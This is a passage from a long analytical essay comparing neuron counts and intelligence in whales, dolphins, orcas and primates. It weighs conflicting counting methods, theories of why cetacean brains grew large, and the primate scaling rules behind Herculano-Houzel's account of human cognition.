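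The methods also agree on pigs. A team that included Pakkenberg estimated 430 million neocortical neurons for domestic pigs with brains of 134 g. Kazu and colleagues studied a much smaller pig brain, but their equation gives about 480 million for one of 134 g. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* found good agreement between the two methods in the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee. The problem with the cetacean counts is therefore not a general fault in either method.

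The unevenness of the cortex could cause a larger error than chance, because frames that happened to fall in dense regions would push the estimate upwards. To hold 12.8 billion neurons, the minke whale's grey matter would need an average of 11,263 per milligram. The densest block in the new data had 4,510. If every frame had landed in tissue that dense, the total would have been only about 5 billion. Frames confined to the densest layers of the cortex could still mislead, since each block contains all the layers and its density is an average across them. But Mortensen and colleagues counted through the full depth of the cortex and still got more than ten times the predicted number.

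A better reason to distrust the porpoise figure is that it conflicts with another group's measurements. Mortensen and colleagues cite a density of 98,700 neurons per cubic millimetre for porpoises. (A cubic millimetre of cortex weighs about a milligram, so densities per cubic millimetre and per milligram are nearly interchangeable.) *Stereology of the neocortex in Odontocetes* reports the other group's measurements of two layers of cortex in porpoises and bottlenose dolphins, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give the range of its results as 12,000 to 40,000. Both groups used stereology, yet the 98,700 average for the whole cortex is more than twice the other group's maximum for layers that are denser than average.

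Slice-based estimates also differ for dolphins. In Ridgway and colleagues' data, neuron density falls as brain size increases from the common dolphin to the bottlenose dolphin to the orca. A pilot whale's brain is between the last two in size, so its density should be about 16,600 neurons per cubic millimetre, roughly half of what the Copenhagen laboratory reported. That would give pilot whales about 20 billion cortical neurons instead of 37 billion. The lower count is still comparable to a human's, but such a large difference between two teams studying the same family of animals suggests that neither density is very reliable.

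### Shrinkage, mistaken cells and failed staining

If sampling doesn't explain the gap, something must have distorted the density that the stereologists measured, or hidden neurons from the fractionator, or both.

Shrinkage is one possible explanation for the disagreement. Tissue contracts when researchers dry it and embed it in wax or resin, which packs the neurons closer together. If a researcher measures volume before the shrinkage and density after it, the total will be too high. *Multimodal Assessment of Bottlenose Dolphin Auditory Nuclei* describes a dolphin brain that presumably lost at least half its volume in celloidin, an older embedding material. The count for a hearing centre in its brainstem was 2.15 million neurons, compared with 316,000 in another dolphin of the same species. Shrinkage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because halving the volume only doubles the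 density, and a striped dolphin's brain that had gone through similar processing gave a number close to the lower one.

Tissue shrinkage does not explain the Copenhagen estimates well. Mortensen and colleagues embedded their sections in resin and report that the tissue shrank by less than 5%. For the minke whale, according to Walløe and colleagues, the laboratory estimated the total by dividing the number of cells counted by the known fraction of tissue sampled. That calculation does not use the volume of the cortex, so shrinkage should have little effect on it, as long as the researchers measure the thickness of their sections correctly. Shrinkage is more likely to have affected the orca estimate, because Ridgway and colleagues embedded their samples in paraffin wax and their formula for density does not correct for it. But the tissue would have had to shrink to about a ninth of its volume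 to turn 4.7 billion neurons into 43 billion.

Alternatively, the stereologists may have mistaken glia for neurons. They identified neurons by a clear nucleus with a dark spot in the middle and pale material around it, and glia by their smaller size and lack of pale surround. Because glia greatly outnumber neurons in whales, even a low error rate could greatly inflate the neuron count. In the minke whale, misreading about 9% of the glia as neurons would be enough to raise the count from 3.2 billion to 12.8 billion.

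For the pilot whale, the error rate would have to be about 21%, and nine out of ten cells recorded as neurons would really have been glia. It is hard to believe that experienced anatomists would so often confuse cells of very different sizes. Poth (2005), in *Neuron numbers in sensory cortices of five delphinids*, also provides some direct evidence against such errors in other dolphins. Poth used an additional stain for a protein found in glia and reported that the neuron counts contained only neurons. However, the stain marks only some types of glia, so it could have missed others.

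The fractionator has a corresponding weakness, because it counts any neuron that fails to take the NeuN stain as a non-neuronal cell. To explain the minke whale discrepancy, about 10 billion of the 12.8 billion neurons would have to have gone unstained.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues considered whether their method had failed and rejected the idea. Their main argument is that the cortex has the neuron density expected for a hoofed mammal's cortex of that size. This is somewhat circular, since the dispute is about whether whales follow the pattern of their land relatives. They also point out that the density of non-neuronal cells was normal for a mammal. But the cortex had 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells, so 10 billion unstained neurons counted among them would have made up less than a tenth of the total, too small a difference to notice on a graph that covers mammals from mice to elephants.

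The stain clearly worked in the cerebellum, where it marked 54 billion neurons, about as many as expected. Whether it worked everywhere is less clear. The brainstem and the other regions outside the cortex and cerebellum had the lowest density of neurons recorded in those regions for any mammal, about a third of what would be expected for their mass. The team thinks whales need fewer neurons there because they have lost their limbs. That may be right, but patchy staining would also produce a low count.

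Recent work gives the fractionator some support on whether delayed preservation weakens the NeuN stain. In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) compared mouse brains preserved immediately after death with others preserved five hours later. NeuN stained 63% of cells in both groups. The whale's brain was removed from the skull within an hour. But the mouse is a poor guide to the whale, because preservative takes much longer to soak into a 2.7 kg brain. The hoofed mammals' brains, by contrast, had received preservative through the arteries. Still, the fractionator gives about 16 billion cortical neurons for human autopsy brains, which also soak in preservative after a delay, so slow preservation doesn't usually ruin the stain.

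Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues seem to have compared glia counts from different tissue. They attribute a third of their 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells to blood vessels and call the remaining 89 billion an excellent match for the 98.2 billion glia in the 2007 estimate. If the match holds, the two methods disagree only about neurons, and a general counting error is unlikely. However, the 133.5 billion includes cells in the white matter beneath the cortex, while the 2007 figure is for the neocortex, which in the laboratory's pilot whale study meant grey matter only.

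The fractionator found 47.5 billion non-neuronal cells in the grey matter, or about 32 billion glia after the same deduction. The stereological counts are three times as high for glia and nearly five times as high for neurons. Neither misidentified glia nor failed staining can explain both differences alone, because each only shifts cells from one category to the other. Stereology must also have overcounted cells overall, or the fractionator must have destroyed nuclei.

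Plaza-Alonso and colleagues warn that grinding tissue can break the membranes of nuclei and lead to an undercount. It would be strange for this to happen on a huge scale in one whale but not in other mammals prepared the same way, and the whale's non-neuronal cells were about as densely packed as theirs. It seems more likely that the stereological counts are too high, for reasons still unknown.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite early direct counts of 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram in the fin whale, a larger relative of the minke. At that density, the minke whale's grey matter would hold 7 to 8 billion neurons, which falls between the two camps' estimates. This is more than twice the new count but about half the human number.

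### From one minke whale to orcas

The new count comes from half of one brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect individuals of a species to differ by 20% to 50%, which would not explain a fourfold gap. Extrapolating from a minke whale to an orca is riskier, because baleen whales and toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, separated about 30 million years ago. The team says it is only assuming that the same equation holds for both.

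Species sometimes depart from the equations. With the same counting method, raccoons had twice as many cortical neurons as predicted, and a brown bear had about a quarter of the predicted number. If orcas exceeded the prediction by as much as raccoons do, they would have about 9 billion. To match humans, they would need three and a half times the predicted number.

Ridgway and colleagues give a reason to think that orcas might exceed it. They compared an orca with a Cuvier's beaked whale, a deep-diving toothed whale, whose brain was smaller, at 2,004 g. In land mammals other than primates, larger brains normally have lower neuron density, but the orca's density was 44% higher than the beaked whale's. Their figures imply that the orca had 4.7 times as many cortical neurons as the beaked whale, while the hoofed-mammal equation predicts only twice as many.

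The team used the same procedure for both animals, so this ratio may be sound even if both totals are inflated. If the equation's estimate of 2.4 billion for the beaked whale is correct, the ratio gives the orca about 11 billion. This is a rough calculation from one animal of each species, but it shows how 4.7 billion could be far too low and humans could still have more cortical neurons.

A direct comparison of the two methods could settle much of the dispute. Walløe and colleagues accept that the fractionator gives reliable totals, "provided the cells can be identified correctly by a staining method". Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues preserved the left half of their minke whale's brain for work on slices, and stereologists could count the cortical neurons in that half. A result of about 1.6 billion would make the high estimates very hard to defend, while 6 billion would cast doubt on the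 stain used with the fractionator.

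## Why whales have large brains, and how intelligent orcas are

An orca's brain is more than four times as heavy as a human's, though estimates of its cortical neurons range from 4.7 billion to 43 billion. Biologists disagree about why whales evolved such large brains. The main explanations are complex social lives, sound processing, and the need to keep the brain warm in cold water. A brain that grew to produce heat might be no better at thinking than a much smaller one, so the explanation affects how well whales support the large-brain objection.

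### Social life, sound and heat

Marino, Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, defend the social explanation. In a group whose members both cooperate and compete, an animal does better if it can recognise the others, remember how they relate to each other, and adjust when those relationships change. Bottlenose dolphins form alliances, and some of these join into larger ones, which is rare outside our own species. Biologists first developed this idea to explain primate brains, and cetaceans are the latest group they have applied it to, according to Inference's *The Social Cetaceans*. But alliances leave no fossils, and dolphins' relationships today don't show what made their ancestors' brains grow more than 30 million years ago. Animals that had large brains for some other reason might have become more social afterwards.

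Fossils offer more evidence for a link between brain size and sound. Toothed whales find prey by echolocation, making clicks and listening for the echoes. Their brains became larger relative to their bodies at about the time their skulls and ears changed in ways that suit echolocation. In living species, the hearing centres of the brainstem and thalamus, which pass signals on to the cortex, are also greatly enlarged. However, echolocation can't explain every large whale brain. Baleen whales don't echolocate, yet a minke whale's brain weighs about 2.7 kg, although that is small for such a large animal.

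The neuroanatomist Paul Manger proposed the heat explanation in 2006, and Manger, Patzke and colleagues restated the reasoning in *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains* (2021). Cortical neurons work best at 36 to 37 °C and become much less active at 33 °C. The blood that reaches a mammal's brain is usually cooler than the brain, so the brain must produce some of its own heat. Whale brains became large about 32 million years ago, when the oceans were cooling. Manger also argues that a newborn whale needs to weigh more than 6 kg to survive the cold. Only a large mother can have a calf that large, and larger mammals tend to have larger brains.

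Marino, Butti and colleagues (2008), in *A claim in search of evidence*, raised several objections to this. One is that whales' ancestors would have faced the greatest change in heat loss when they moved from land into water, but their brains did not grow then. Manger accepts that about 20 million years passed between whales becoming fully aquatic and their brains becoming large (Fields, in *Are Whales Smarter Than We Are?*, gives 10 million), and thinks the later cooling was the trigger. But the early toothed whales were much smaller than their probable ancestors, and most of the increase in their relative brain size came from this shrinking. The brain itself grew only modestly. Cold water should have favoured larger bodies, which lose heat more slowly for their size.

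The threat from cold may also be overstated. Manger used an estimate that animals lose heat 90 times faster in water than in air, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues repeat it. But Marino and colleagues cite a 1989 correction that puts the ratio for aquatic mammals at only 1.6 to 4.5.

Manger also reported that species living in a wider range of water temperatures had larger brains for their body size. Marino and colleagues found mistakes in Manger's temperature data. For example, Manger had listed humpback whales at −1 to 5 °C, although they winter in Caribbean water of up to 23 °C. After correcting the temperatures for six species and adding the orca and the fin whale, Marino and colleagues found no significant relationship, and the trend went slightly the other way. This part of the case made by Manger and colleagues is therefore weak, though they still cited the original correlation in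 2021.

### The heat-producing proteins

The 2021 study did add new evidence about proteins that help cells produce heat. Cells normally use energy from food to pump protons across a membrane inside their mitochondria, then make fuel as the protons flow back. Uncoupling proteins let protons leak back without making fuel, which releases the energy as heat. Manger and colleagues stained for these proteins in slices of cortex from five whale and porpoise brains and eleven brains from their hoofed relatives. The protein UCP1 appeared in about 90% of cortical neurons in the cetaceans, compared with 35% in the hoofed mammals. A related protein, UCP4, appeared in about 36% of glia in the cetaceans' grey matter and 56% in their white matter, but the stain detected none in the hoofed mammals' glia. Nerve endings that release noradrenaline, a chemical that activates uncoupling proteins in body fat,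 were also about 1.4 times as dense in the cetacean cortex.

The contrast is less striking in individual species. UCP1 appeared in 100% of neurons in the minke and humpback whales, about 75% in porpoises and 58% in the domestic pig. The researchers soaked the whale brains in preservative, but delivered it to the brains of the porpoises and hoofed mammals through their blood vessels. Nobody knows whether this difference affected the staining, but it makes the porpoises the fairer comparison with the hoofed mammals.

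The title of Manger's (2021) article for the public, *We discovered that whale and dolphin brains produce lots of heat*, goes too far, because the team measured proteins, not heat. In the research paper, the team acknowledges that researchers have not firmly established that uncoupling proteins warm the brain. Genetic studies have also reported that the gene for UCP1 no longer works in some cetaceans. The team replies that the altered gene may still make a working protein, since their stain detected it. But they checked the stain on rat fat, which doesn't rule out that it sticks to something else in whales.

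Even if whale brains produce extra heat, they may have become large for another reason and acquired the heating system separately. The 2006 version of the theory also relied on whales having an unusually large number of glia for each neuron. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Manger, found 17.6 non-neuronal cells for every neuron in the minke whale's grey matter. That ratio is very high, but they would expect it in any mammal with such thinly spread neurons, so they conclude that selection did not act on the ratio itself. They still think glia could have taken on a heating role later. There is fairly good evidence that whales have unusual heating proteins, but only poor evidence that a need for heat made their brains large.

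### What dolphins and orcas can do

The most impressive laboratory work is on language comprehension. The psychologist Louis Herman and colleagues taught bottlenose dolphins an artificial language of about 40 symbols, which were either hand gestures or electronic sounds. The symbols stood for objects, actions and relationships, and their order affected the meaning, for example by showing which of two objects to put on top of the other. The rules allowed thousands of instructions, and the dolphins responded appropriately to hundreds that were new to them. In another experiment, a dolphin had to press one paddle if a named object was in the tank and another if it was not. It was right at least 80% of the time.

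Manger dismissed the language work as showing, at best, about 40 learned associations. Marino and colleagues, who include Herman, object that the dolphins could understand new combinations. They seem right, because a dolphin that had only memorised separate associations could not interpret a new sentence whose meaning depended on word order. Still, following instructions is much less than having a conversation, and the experiments do not show that wild dolphins have anything like a human language.

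Other experiments tested memory and imitation. One dolphin heard a list of up to eight short sounds, then another sound, and indicated whether that sound had been on the list. It reliably remembered about five sounds and, like people, remembered the later ones better. In Honolulu, two dolphins learned a signal meaning "imitate" and used it to copy behaviours they had not copied before. They also copied humans, using their tails in place of legs. This suggests they had learned a general idea of imitation.

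Some of the other evidence is easier to question. In one experiment, a dolphin classified sounds as high or low and could press a third paddle when the choice was difficult. Marino and colleagues take this as a sign that dolphins know when they are uncertain, but the dolphin could have learned that the third paddle was the best response to sounds in the middle. They also report that two bottlenose dolphins recognised themselves in a mirror. The value of that result depends on what the mirror test measures, which is unclear if a cleaner wrasse, a small fish, can pass it.

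Manger published a longer critique of the behavioural evidence in 2013. According to Discover's *Are Dolphins Not as Smart as We Thought?*, he argued that many of the best-known studies, including the mirror test, were incomplete or otherwise flawed, and that cetaceans are no more intelligent than other vertebrates. Much of the laboratory evidence does come from very few animals, but his conclusion is too strong, because few vertebrates have shown anything like the dolphins' understanding of new sentences. Marino and colleagues say that among other animals only great apes, particularly bonobos, have shown this.

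These experiments were on bottlenose dolphins, and most of the evidence about orcas comes from the wild. Orcas hunt in groups. Some swim together to make a wave that washes a seal off floating ice, and others separate a whale calf from its mother and drown it. Mothers in some populations appear to teach their calves to catch seals on beaches. Hunting this way takes coordination and learning, but it is hard to tell from observation how much each orca understands about what the others are doing.

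Orcas also have dialects. Each pod, or family group, has its own set of calls, and when two pods that associate share a call, it changes in the same way in both over time. Harbour seals can tell some of the dialects apart. In a 2002 study, they learned to ignore the calls of local fish-eating orcas but continued to react to local mammal-eating orcas and to unfamiliar fish-eaters. Groups with different calls and feeding habits can live in the same waters, so orcas probably learn these traditions from other members of their group.

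Manger points out that birds also copy each other's songs, with occasional errors. Marino and colleagues reply that random errors would make songs drift apart, whereas all the humpback whales in a population sing the same song. One population replaced its whole song with another population's. Their reply gives good evidence of social learning, but social learning doesn't require human-level reasoning, and many birds have it too.

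### Whether a trained orca could outthink a human

In 2024 Simon Skade, who wanted to teach captive orcas an artificial language, argued that they might be better than humans at abstract problems if they had a comparable education. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Orcas have about 43 billion cortical neurons, and humans have about 21 billion.
2. Among other mammals, species with more cortical neurons generally seem more intelligent.
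3. Orcas live in complex groups and learn hunting techniques from each other, so selection could have favoured intelligence. They also eat about 50 times as many calories as humans, which makes a large brain easier to afford.
4. Orcas have no hands, so they could be very intelligent without developing technology.
5. Humans evolved as hunter-gatherers and later turned out to be able to do science. Orca intelligence might also extend to problems that orcas never face in the wild.

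The fourth step is a reasonable warning against judging orcas by their lack of tools, but it only removes evidence against their intelligence. The second step is the weakest. Skade and a friend scored the intelligence of several species based on their own impressions, and the scores rose with the number of cortical neurons. They left out humans, who Skade acknowledged would have been far above the trend. This seriously weakens the argument's comparison of orcas with humans, because it suggests that something besides neuron count contributed a lot to human intelligence.

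Skade later estimated a 20% chance that the average orca's potential was at least 6 standard deviations above the human average. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much individuals typically vary, and is 15 points on an IQ scale.) A critic replied with a calculation meant to show that even twice as much brain would not make such a large difference:

1. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 12%. Increasing something by 12% six times in a row roughly doubles it, so a doubled brain is about 6 standard deviations above average.
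2. Brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, so a person 1 standard deviation above average in brain size should be about 0.3 above average in IQ. For a doubled brain, 6 × 0.3 gives 1.8 standard deviations, or 27 IQ points.
3. Good nutrition or fewer harmful mutations might increase both brain size and IQ, so the critic reduced the effect of doubling to 1.2.
4. Human brains are probably better suited to research in ways unrelated to size. The critic subtracted 4 standard deviations for this, which put orcas 2.8 below the human average.

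After allowing for uncertainty in these numbers and for what orcas do, the critic estimated about a 1% chance that orcas are more than 4 standard deviations above humans in intelligence. Skade came to think that the critic's method might be reasonable and that 6 standard deviations was much less likely than it had first seemed.

Both of the main steps are doubtful when applied to another species. Healthy people almost never have brains 6 standard deviations above average, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. The predicted gain also depends on whether the standard deviations compound. If each one instead adds 12% of the average brain, a doubled brain is more than 8 standard deviations above average, and the predicted gain is 2.5 instead of 1.8.

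More fundamentally, the correlation of 0.3 may not apply between species, because it comes from comparing people, whose brains all have the same basic design. Skade suggested that the effect of size could be larger between species, because a species has many generations to adapt to its larger brain, whereas in a person with an unusually large brain, the rest of the brain's development is still suited to an average one. The effect could also be smaller, if the extra tissue does something other than reasoning. An elephant's brain is about 3.4 times as heavy as a human's, so at 1.8 standard deviations per doubling, the average elephant would have an IQ of about 148. The critic avoids this kind of result by subtracting 4 standard deviations for other differences, but that number is a guess, with a range from 1 to 8, and the answer depends largely on it.

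The low neuron count published in 2025 weakens Skade's argument more than the IQ calculation does. Skade wrote that the orca's brain was the only evidence suggesting that orcas might be significantly smarter than humans. If the prediction of 4.7 billion neurons is right, orcas have less than a third as many as humans. The critic's formula, again at 1.8 standard deviations per doubling, would then place orcas 3.2 standard deviations below humans before subtracting anything for other differences. Even with 11 billion neurons, they would start about 1 below. The formula is no more reliable when it places orcas below humans than when it places them above, but there would no longer be a surplus of neurons to explain. Skade's argument could still hold, but it now depends on the older counts being right.

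### What this means for the large-brain objection

If the social explanation is right, whales are better evidence for the objection than elephants. Selection would have favoured larger whale brains because they improved thinking, and made some much heavier than ours, without producing human-level intelligence. Apart from a second increase in dolphins, the size of whales' brains relative to their bodies has stayed mostly the same for about 30 million years. This counts against the idea that a lineage that starts becoming more intelligent will continue to do so.

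However, the same explanation makes it harder to call human intelligence an accident, because social life would have favoured intelligence separately in primates and whales. Similarly, *Beautiful Minds* points out that dolphins' frontal lobes are organised very differently from those of apes, so if dolphins do recognise themselves in the mirror test, that ability doesn't depend on one particular brain architecture.

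The acoustic explanation weakens the objection. If much of a whale's extra brain processes echoes, the whale may have no more capacity for general reasoning than an animal with a smaller brain, just as most of the elephant's neurons may be devoted to its trunk. This defence works best for dolphins and other toothed whales.

If whales' extra brain mass serves to produce heat, it would not add brain power, and whales would hardly be a counterexample. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that neurons containing UCP1 might produce heat with energy they would otherwise use for signalling. The minke whale's cortical neurons also have fewer branches and connection points than a giraffe's, so judging whales even by their low neuron count could overestimate their abilities.

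Manger and colleagues conclude more broadly that biologists should reconsider why humans and elephants have large brains. They think a lineage's starting brain is one of the best guides to what a larger version will be able to do. Early whales could be more than 14 metres long but had only about 50 square centimetres of cortex, whereas human ancestors started with a brain much like a modern ape's. If the researchers are right, enlarging a brain leads to human-level intelligence only in lineages with a suitable starting point, which would make human intelligence more contingent. But whales support this only if their brains grew for reasons other than thinking, and the evidence for heat as the cause is weak.

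## The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

Manger and colleagues claim that a lineage's starting brain limits what a larger version can do. This claim has better support in primates than in whales. When a primate lineage evolves a larger cortex, it gains far more neurons than another mammal would. Human ancestors therefore started with an advantage that the ancestors of elephants and whales lacked. Herculano-Houzel thinks this advantage and the size of the human brain may be enough to explain human cognitive abilities.

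### Neuronal scaling rules

A neuronal scaling rule relates the mass of a brain structure to its number of neurons within a group of species:

mass = c × (number of neurons)^a

The constant c sets the overall scale, and the exponent a determines how quickly the structure's mass grows as it gains neurons. If a is 1, doubling the number of neurons doubles the mass. If a is greater than 1, the mass grows faster than the number of neurons.

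For the cortex, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give an exponent of 1.576 in non-primate mammals and 1.087 in primates. Suppose a cortex evolves to have ten times as many neurons:

1. In a non-primate, its mass increases by a factor of 10^1.576, or about 38.
2. In a primate, its mass increases by a factor of 10^1.087, or about 12.
3. The non-primate now has ten times the neurons in 38 times the tissue, so its neuron density has fallen to about a quarter of what it was. The primate still has about four-fifths of its original density.

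Under the same exponents, doubling the mass of the cortex increases its number of neurons by about 55% in a non-primate and 89% in a primate, so the gap widens with each doubling. For a cortex of 2,052 g, the size of the minke whale's, the team's equations predict 35.9 billion neurons in a primate and 3.4 billion in a non-primate, close to the 3.2 billion the whale had.

No primate has a cortex that heavy, so 35.9 billion is an extrapolation, but living animals with brains of similar size also differ in neuron count. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares the capybara, a rodent, with the capuchin monkey. The capybara's brain weighs 75 g and has 1.6 billion neurons, 0.3 billion of them in the cortex. The capuchin's brain weighs only 52 g but has 3.7 billion neurons, 1.1 billion of them in the cortex.

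The difference comes from neuron size. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, inferred neuron size from neuron density, as researchers did for the elephant. In most mammals, the average neuron gets much larger as the cortex gains neurons, but in primates it hardly grows.

Rodents, hoofed mammals, shrews and the elephant's smaller relatives all have the same relation between the mass of the cortex and its number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer that early mammals had it too and that primates departed from it. They also argue that primates' dense visual cortex could explain only a small part of the difference. The main visual area has about a third of the cortical neurons in non-human primates, so it might account for an excess of about 30%, but monkeys have three to five times as many cortical neurons as rodents and hoofed mammals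 with a cortex of the same mass.

Small neurons may also make a large cortex faster, because signals travel shorter distances. The team estimates that when the number of neurons in the cortex increases tenfold, signals take nearly three times as long to cross it in rodents, but only about one and a half times as long in primates.

### How many neurons humans have

For decades, textbooks stated that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia. When Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists about these numbers in 2007, most thought they were established, but none could name an original source. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting and concluded that there is less than one glial cell per neuron.

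In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) used the isotropic fractionator on the brains of four men and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Their average is the usual figure today.

The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated how far the average of this small sample of four brains might be from the average for all men. The margin at 95% confidence is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion neurons, which gives a range of 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same counting method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the range for men.

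The women's brains were lighter, at 1,291 g on average compared with 1,509 g for the men's. Neuron numbers in the five women's brains did not rise in proportion to mass. The lightest, at 1,014 g, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1,403 g, had 63 billion. If the numbers did rise proportionally, women's brains as heavy as the men's would have about 79 billion neurons, and most of the disagreement would disappear. The lack of such a pattern does not contradict the primate scaling rule, which compares species and need not apply to individuals within one.

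Roberto Lent, whose group counted the women's neurons, replied to Goriely in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defends the usual figure but recommends using it cautiously.

The disagreement about the cortex is larger, and it matters more here because Herculano-Houzel's explanation depends mainly on cortical neurons. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, compares four counts, the latest by Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*:

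| Count | People | Method | Average cortical neurons | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haug | 111 | slices | 16.5 billion | 10–25 billion |
| Copenhagen laboratory | 94 | slices | 21 billion | 14.7–32 billion |
| Azevedo and colleagues | 4 | isotropic fractionator | 16.3 billion | not given |
| Castro-Fonseca and colleagues | 43 | isotropic fractionator | 10.2 billion | 7.2–14.4 billion |

The last two counts used the same method, but one average is 60% higher than the other. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues left out the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala, though those two structures have only about a quarter of a billion neurons. Age is not a good explanation either, because the team found that people keep their cortical neurons as they get older.

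Even the lowest human average, 10.2 billion cortical neurons, is nearly twice the elephant's count and three times the minke whale's, but it is only slightly more than the 9 billion estimated for gorillas and orangutans. The person with the fewest neurons in the study was cognitively healthy and had 7.2 billion, slightly fewer than the 7.4 billion reported for one female chimpanzee. The ape estimates may be too high, and different laboratories may count differently. But if these numbers are right, the number of cortical neurons alone does not distinguish humans from apes.

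### The *Human Advantage* thesis

Herculano-Houzel made the case for general readers in *The Human Advantage*, a book she discussed in Brain Science's *Counting Neurons with Dr. Suzana Herculano-Houzel*. The argument has four steps:

1. Primates fit more neurons into a brain of a given size than most other mammals do.
2. Humans have the largest brain of any living primate.
3. Humans therefore have more neurons, at least in the cortex, than any other animal.
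4. Cognitive ability depends mainly on the number of neurons, so human abilities need no special kind of brain.

To test whether the human brain is an ordinary primate brain of its size, Herculano-Houzel calculated what a rodent and a primate would have if their brains weighed 1.5 kg:

| | Rodent, predicted | Primate, predicted | Human, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion neurons | 93 billion | 86 billion |
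| Cortex | 2 billion neurons | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion neurons | 61 billion | 69 billion |
| Mass of cortex | 1,154 g | 1,412 g | 1,233 g |

The human neuron count is only 7% below the primate prediction and seven times the rodent prediction. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kg. Goriely objects to scaling laws that depend on so few brains, but no plausible error in the human count could bring it down to the rodent prediction. Even the five women had more than five times as many neurons as that prediction.

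The match is poorer in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel describes the human cortex as slightly below expectations, but its 16 billion neurons are more than a third below the predicted 25 billion. This is partly because the human cortex is lighter than predicted, but even for its actual mass, the rule predicts about 22 billion. The total for the whole brain matches so closely partly because the cerebellum has more neurons than predicted. The cortical shortfall doesn't support the view that humans have exceptionally many neurons for a primate, since that would require more neurons than predicted. But it shows that the rule is only a rough guide to the cortex, the part of the brain that matters most to the thesis.

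The third step was originally a claim about the whole brain. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would have the most neurons of any animal. In 2009 she had estimated that an African elephant would have 23 billion if elephants followed the rodent rules, less than a tenth of what her team later counted. The claim now holds only for the cortex, where humans seem to have the most neurons unless the high counts for dolphins are correct.

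The fourth step is the hardest to defend. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's, and a gorilla's has about three times as many as a baboon's. If ability increased with the logarithm of the number of neurons, the gap in ability between gorillas and humans would be about as large as the gap between baboons and gorillas, but gorillas have nothing like human language or technology. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability could increase exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, or could jump once a brain passes some threshold. Either is possible, but nobody has measured such a curve, and a threshold is difficult to test when only one species is above it.

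Human brains also differ from ape brains in their wiring. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres connecting areas involved in producing and understanding speech, is well developed in humans and much smaller in chimpanzees. According to Pittella, the main speech-production area in humans also has more space between its cell bodies for branches and synapses than the same area in great apes. The human brain can therefore have an ordinary number of neurons for a primate brain of its size and still have unusual connections. Herculano-Houzel accepts that such differences could matter alongside the number of neurons, but it is hard to know how much each contributes when they occur together in one species.

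### How unusual the growth was

If the human brain follows the primate scaling rules even roughly, it is unusual mainly in its size. Pittella gives a cranial capacity of 413 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early human relative, 600 to 640 for *Homo habilis*, 900 to 1,041 for *Homo erectus*, and 1,350 for modern humans. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas used brain size and the primate rules to estimate that the whole brain had 27 to 35 billion neurons in *Australopithecus* and its relative *Paranthropus*, 62 billion in *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion in *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals. Fossils preserve no neurons, so these estimates depend on the scaling rules and cannot be used to confirm them.

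Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and Robert Barton (2024) compared this growth with that of other mammals in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, using about 1,500 species. Researchers had usually assumed that brain mass plotted against body mass on logarithmic scales forms a straight line. The team found a curve that levels off in the largest animals, so a straight line makes large animals' brains look unusually small. After correcting for the curve, they found that relative brain size had evolved more than 20 times as fast in the human lineage as in other mammals.

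They also found a general tendency for relative brain size to increase over time in only three orders, primates, rodents and carnivores, and it was by far the strongest in primates. This counts against any inevitability argument that treats brain growth as a general rule of mammalian evolution. It also makes human brain growth less of an isolated case, since our ancestors belonged to the order in which brains were already growing most consistently.

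Relative brain size can also rise mainly because bodies shrink, as it did in early toothed whales. In *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021), Jeroen Smaers and colleagues found that major shifts in the relationship between brain and body size across living and fossil species often came mainly from changes in body size. A high relative brain size is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured intelligence.

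Herculano-Houzel makes a similar argument about apes. The human EQ of about 7 comes from a comparison with mammals as a whole. On a line fitted to a sample of monkeys and prosimians, without great apes, the human brain is only about 10% away from the expected size, and gorillas have unusually large bodies for their brains. How exceptional humans seem therefore depends on which species they are compared with. But the growth of the human brain is real whichever species are used, because it is still about three times as heavy as a gorilla's, and gorillas are at least as large as people.

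### The energy cost and the cooking hypothesis

Neurons are expensive to run. When Herculano-Houzel divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species of rodents and primates, including humans, the cost per neuron was about the same in all of them. It averaged 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. At that rate:

1. A human brain with 86 billion neurons uses 86 × 6, or 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of the body's total.
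2. An ancestor with a brain the size of an orangutan's would have had about 60 billion fewer neurons.
3. Its descendants therefore had to find another 360 kilocalories a day.

The 6 kilocalories is an average across the whole brain. Cortical neurons use more energy than cerebellar ones, so a lineage that added only cortical neurons would need more than the average for each. The average applies to primates because their cortex and cerebellum gain neurons together.

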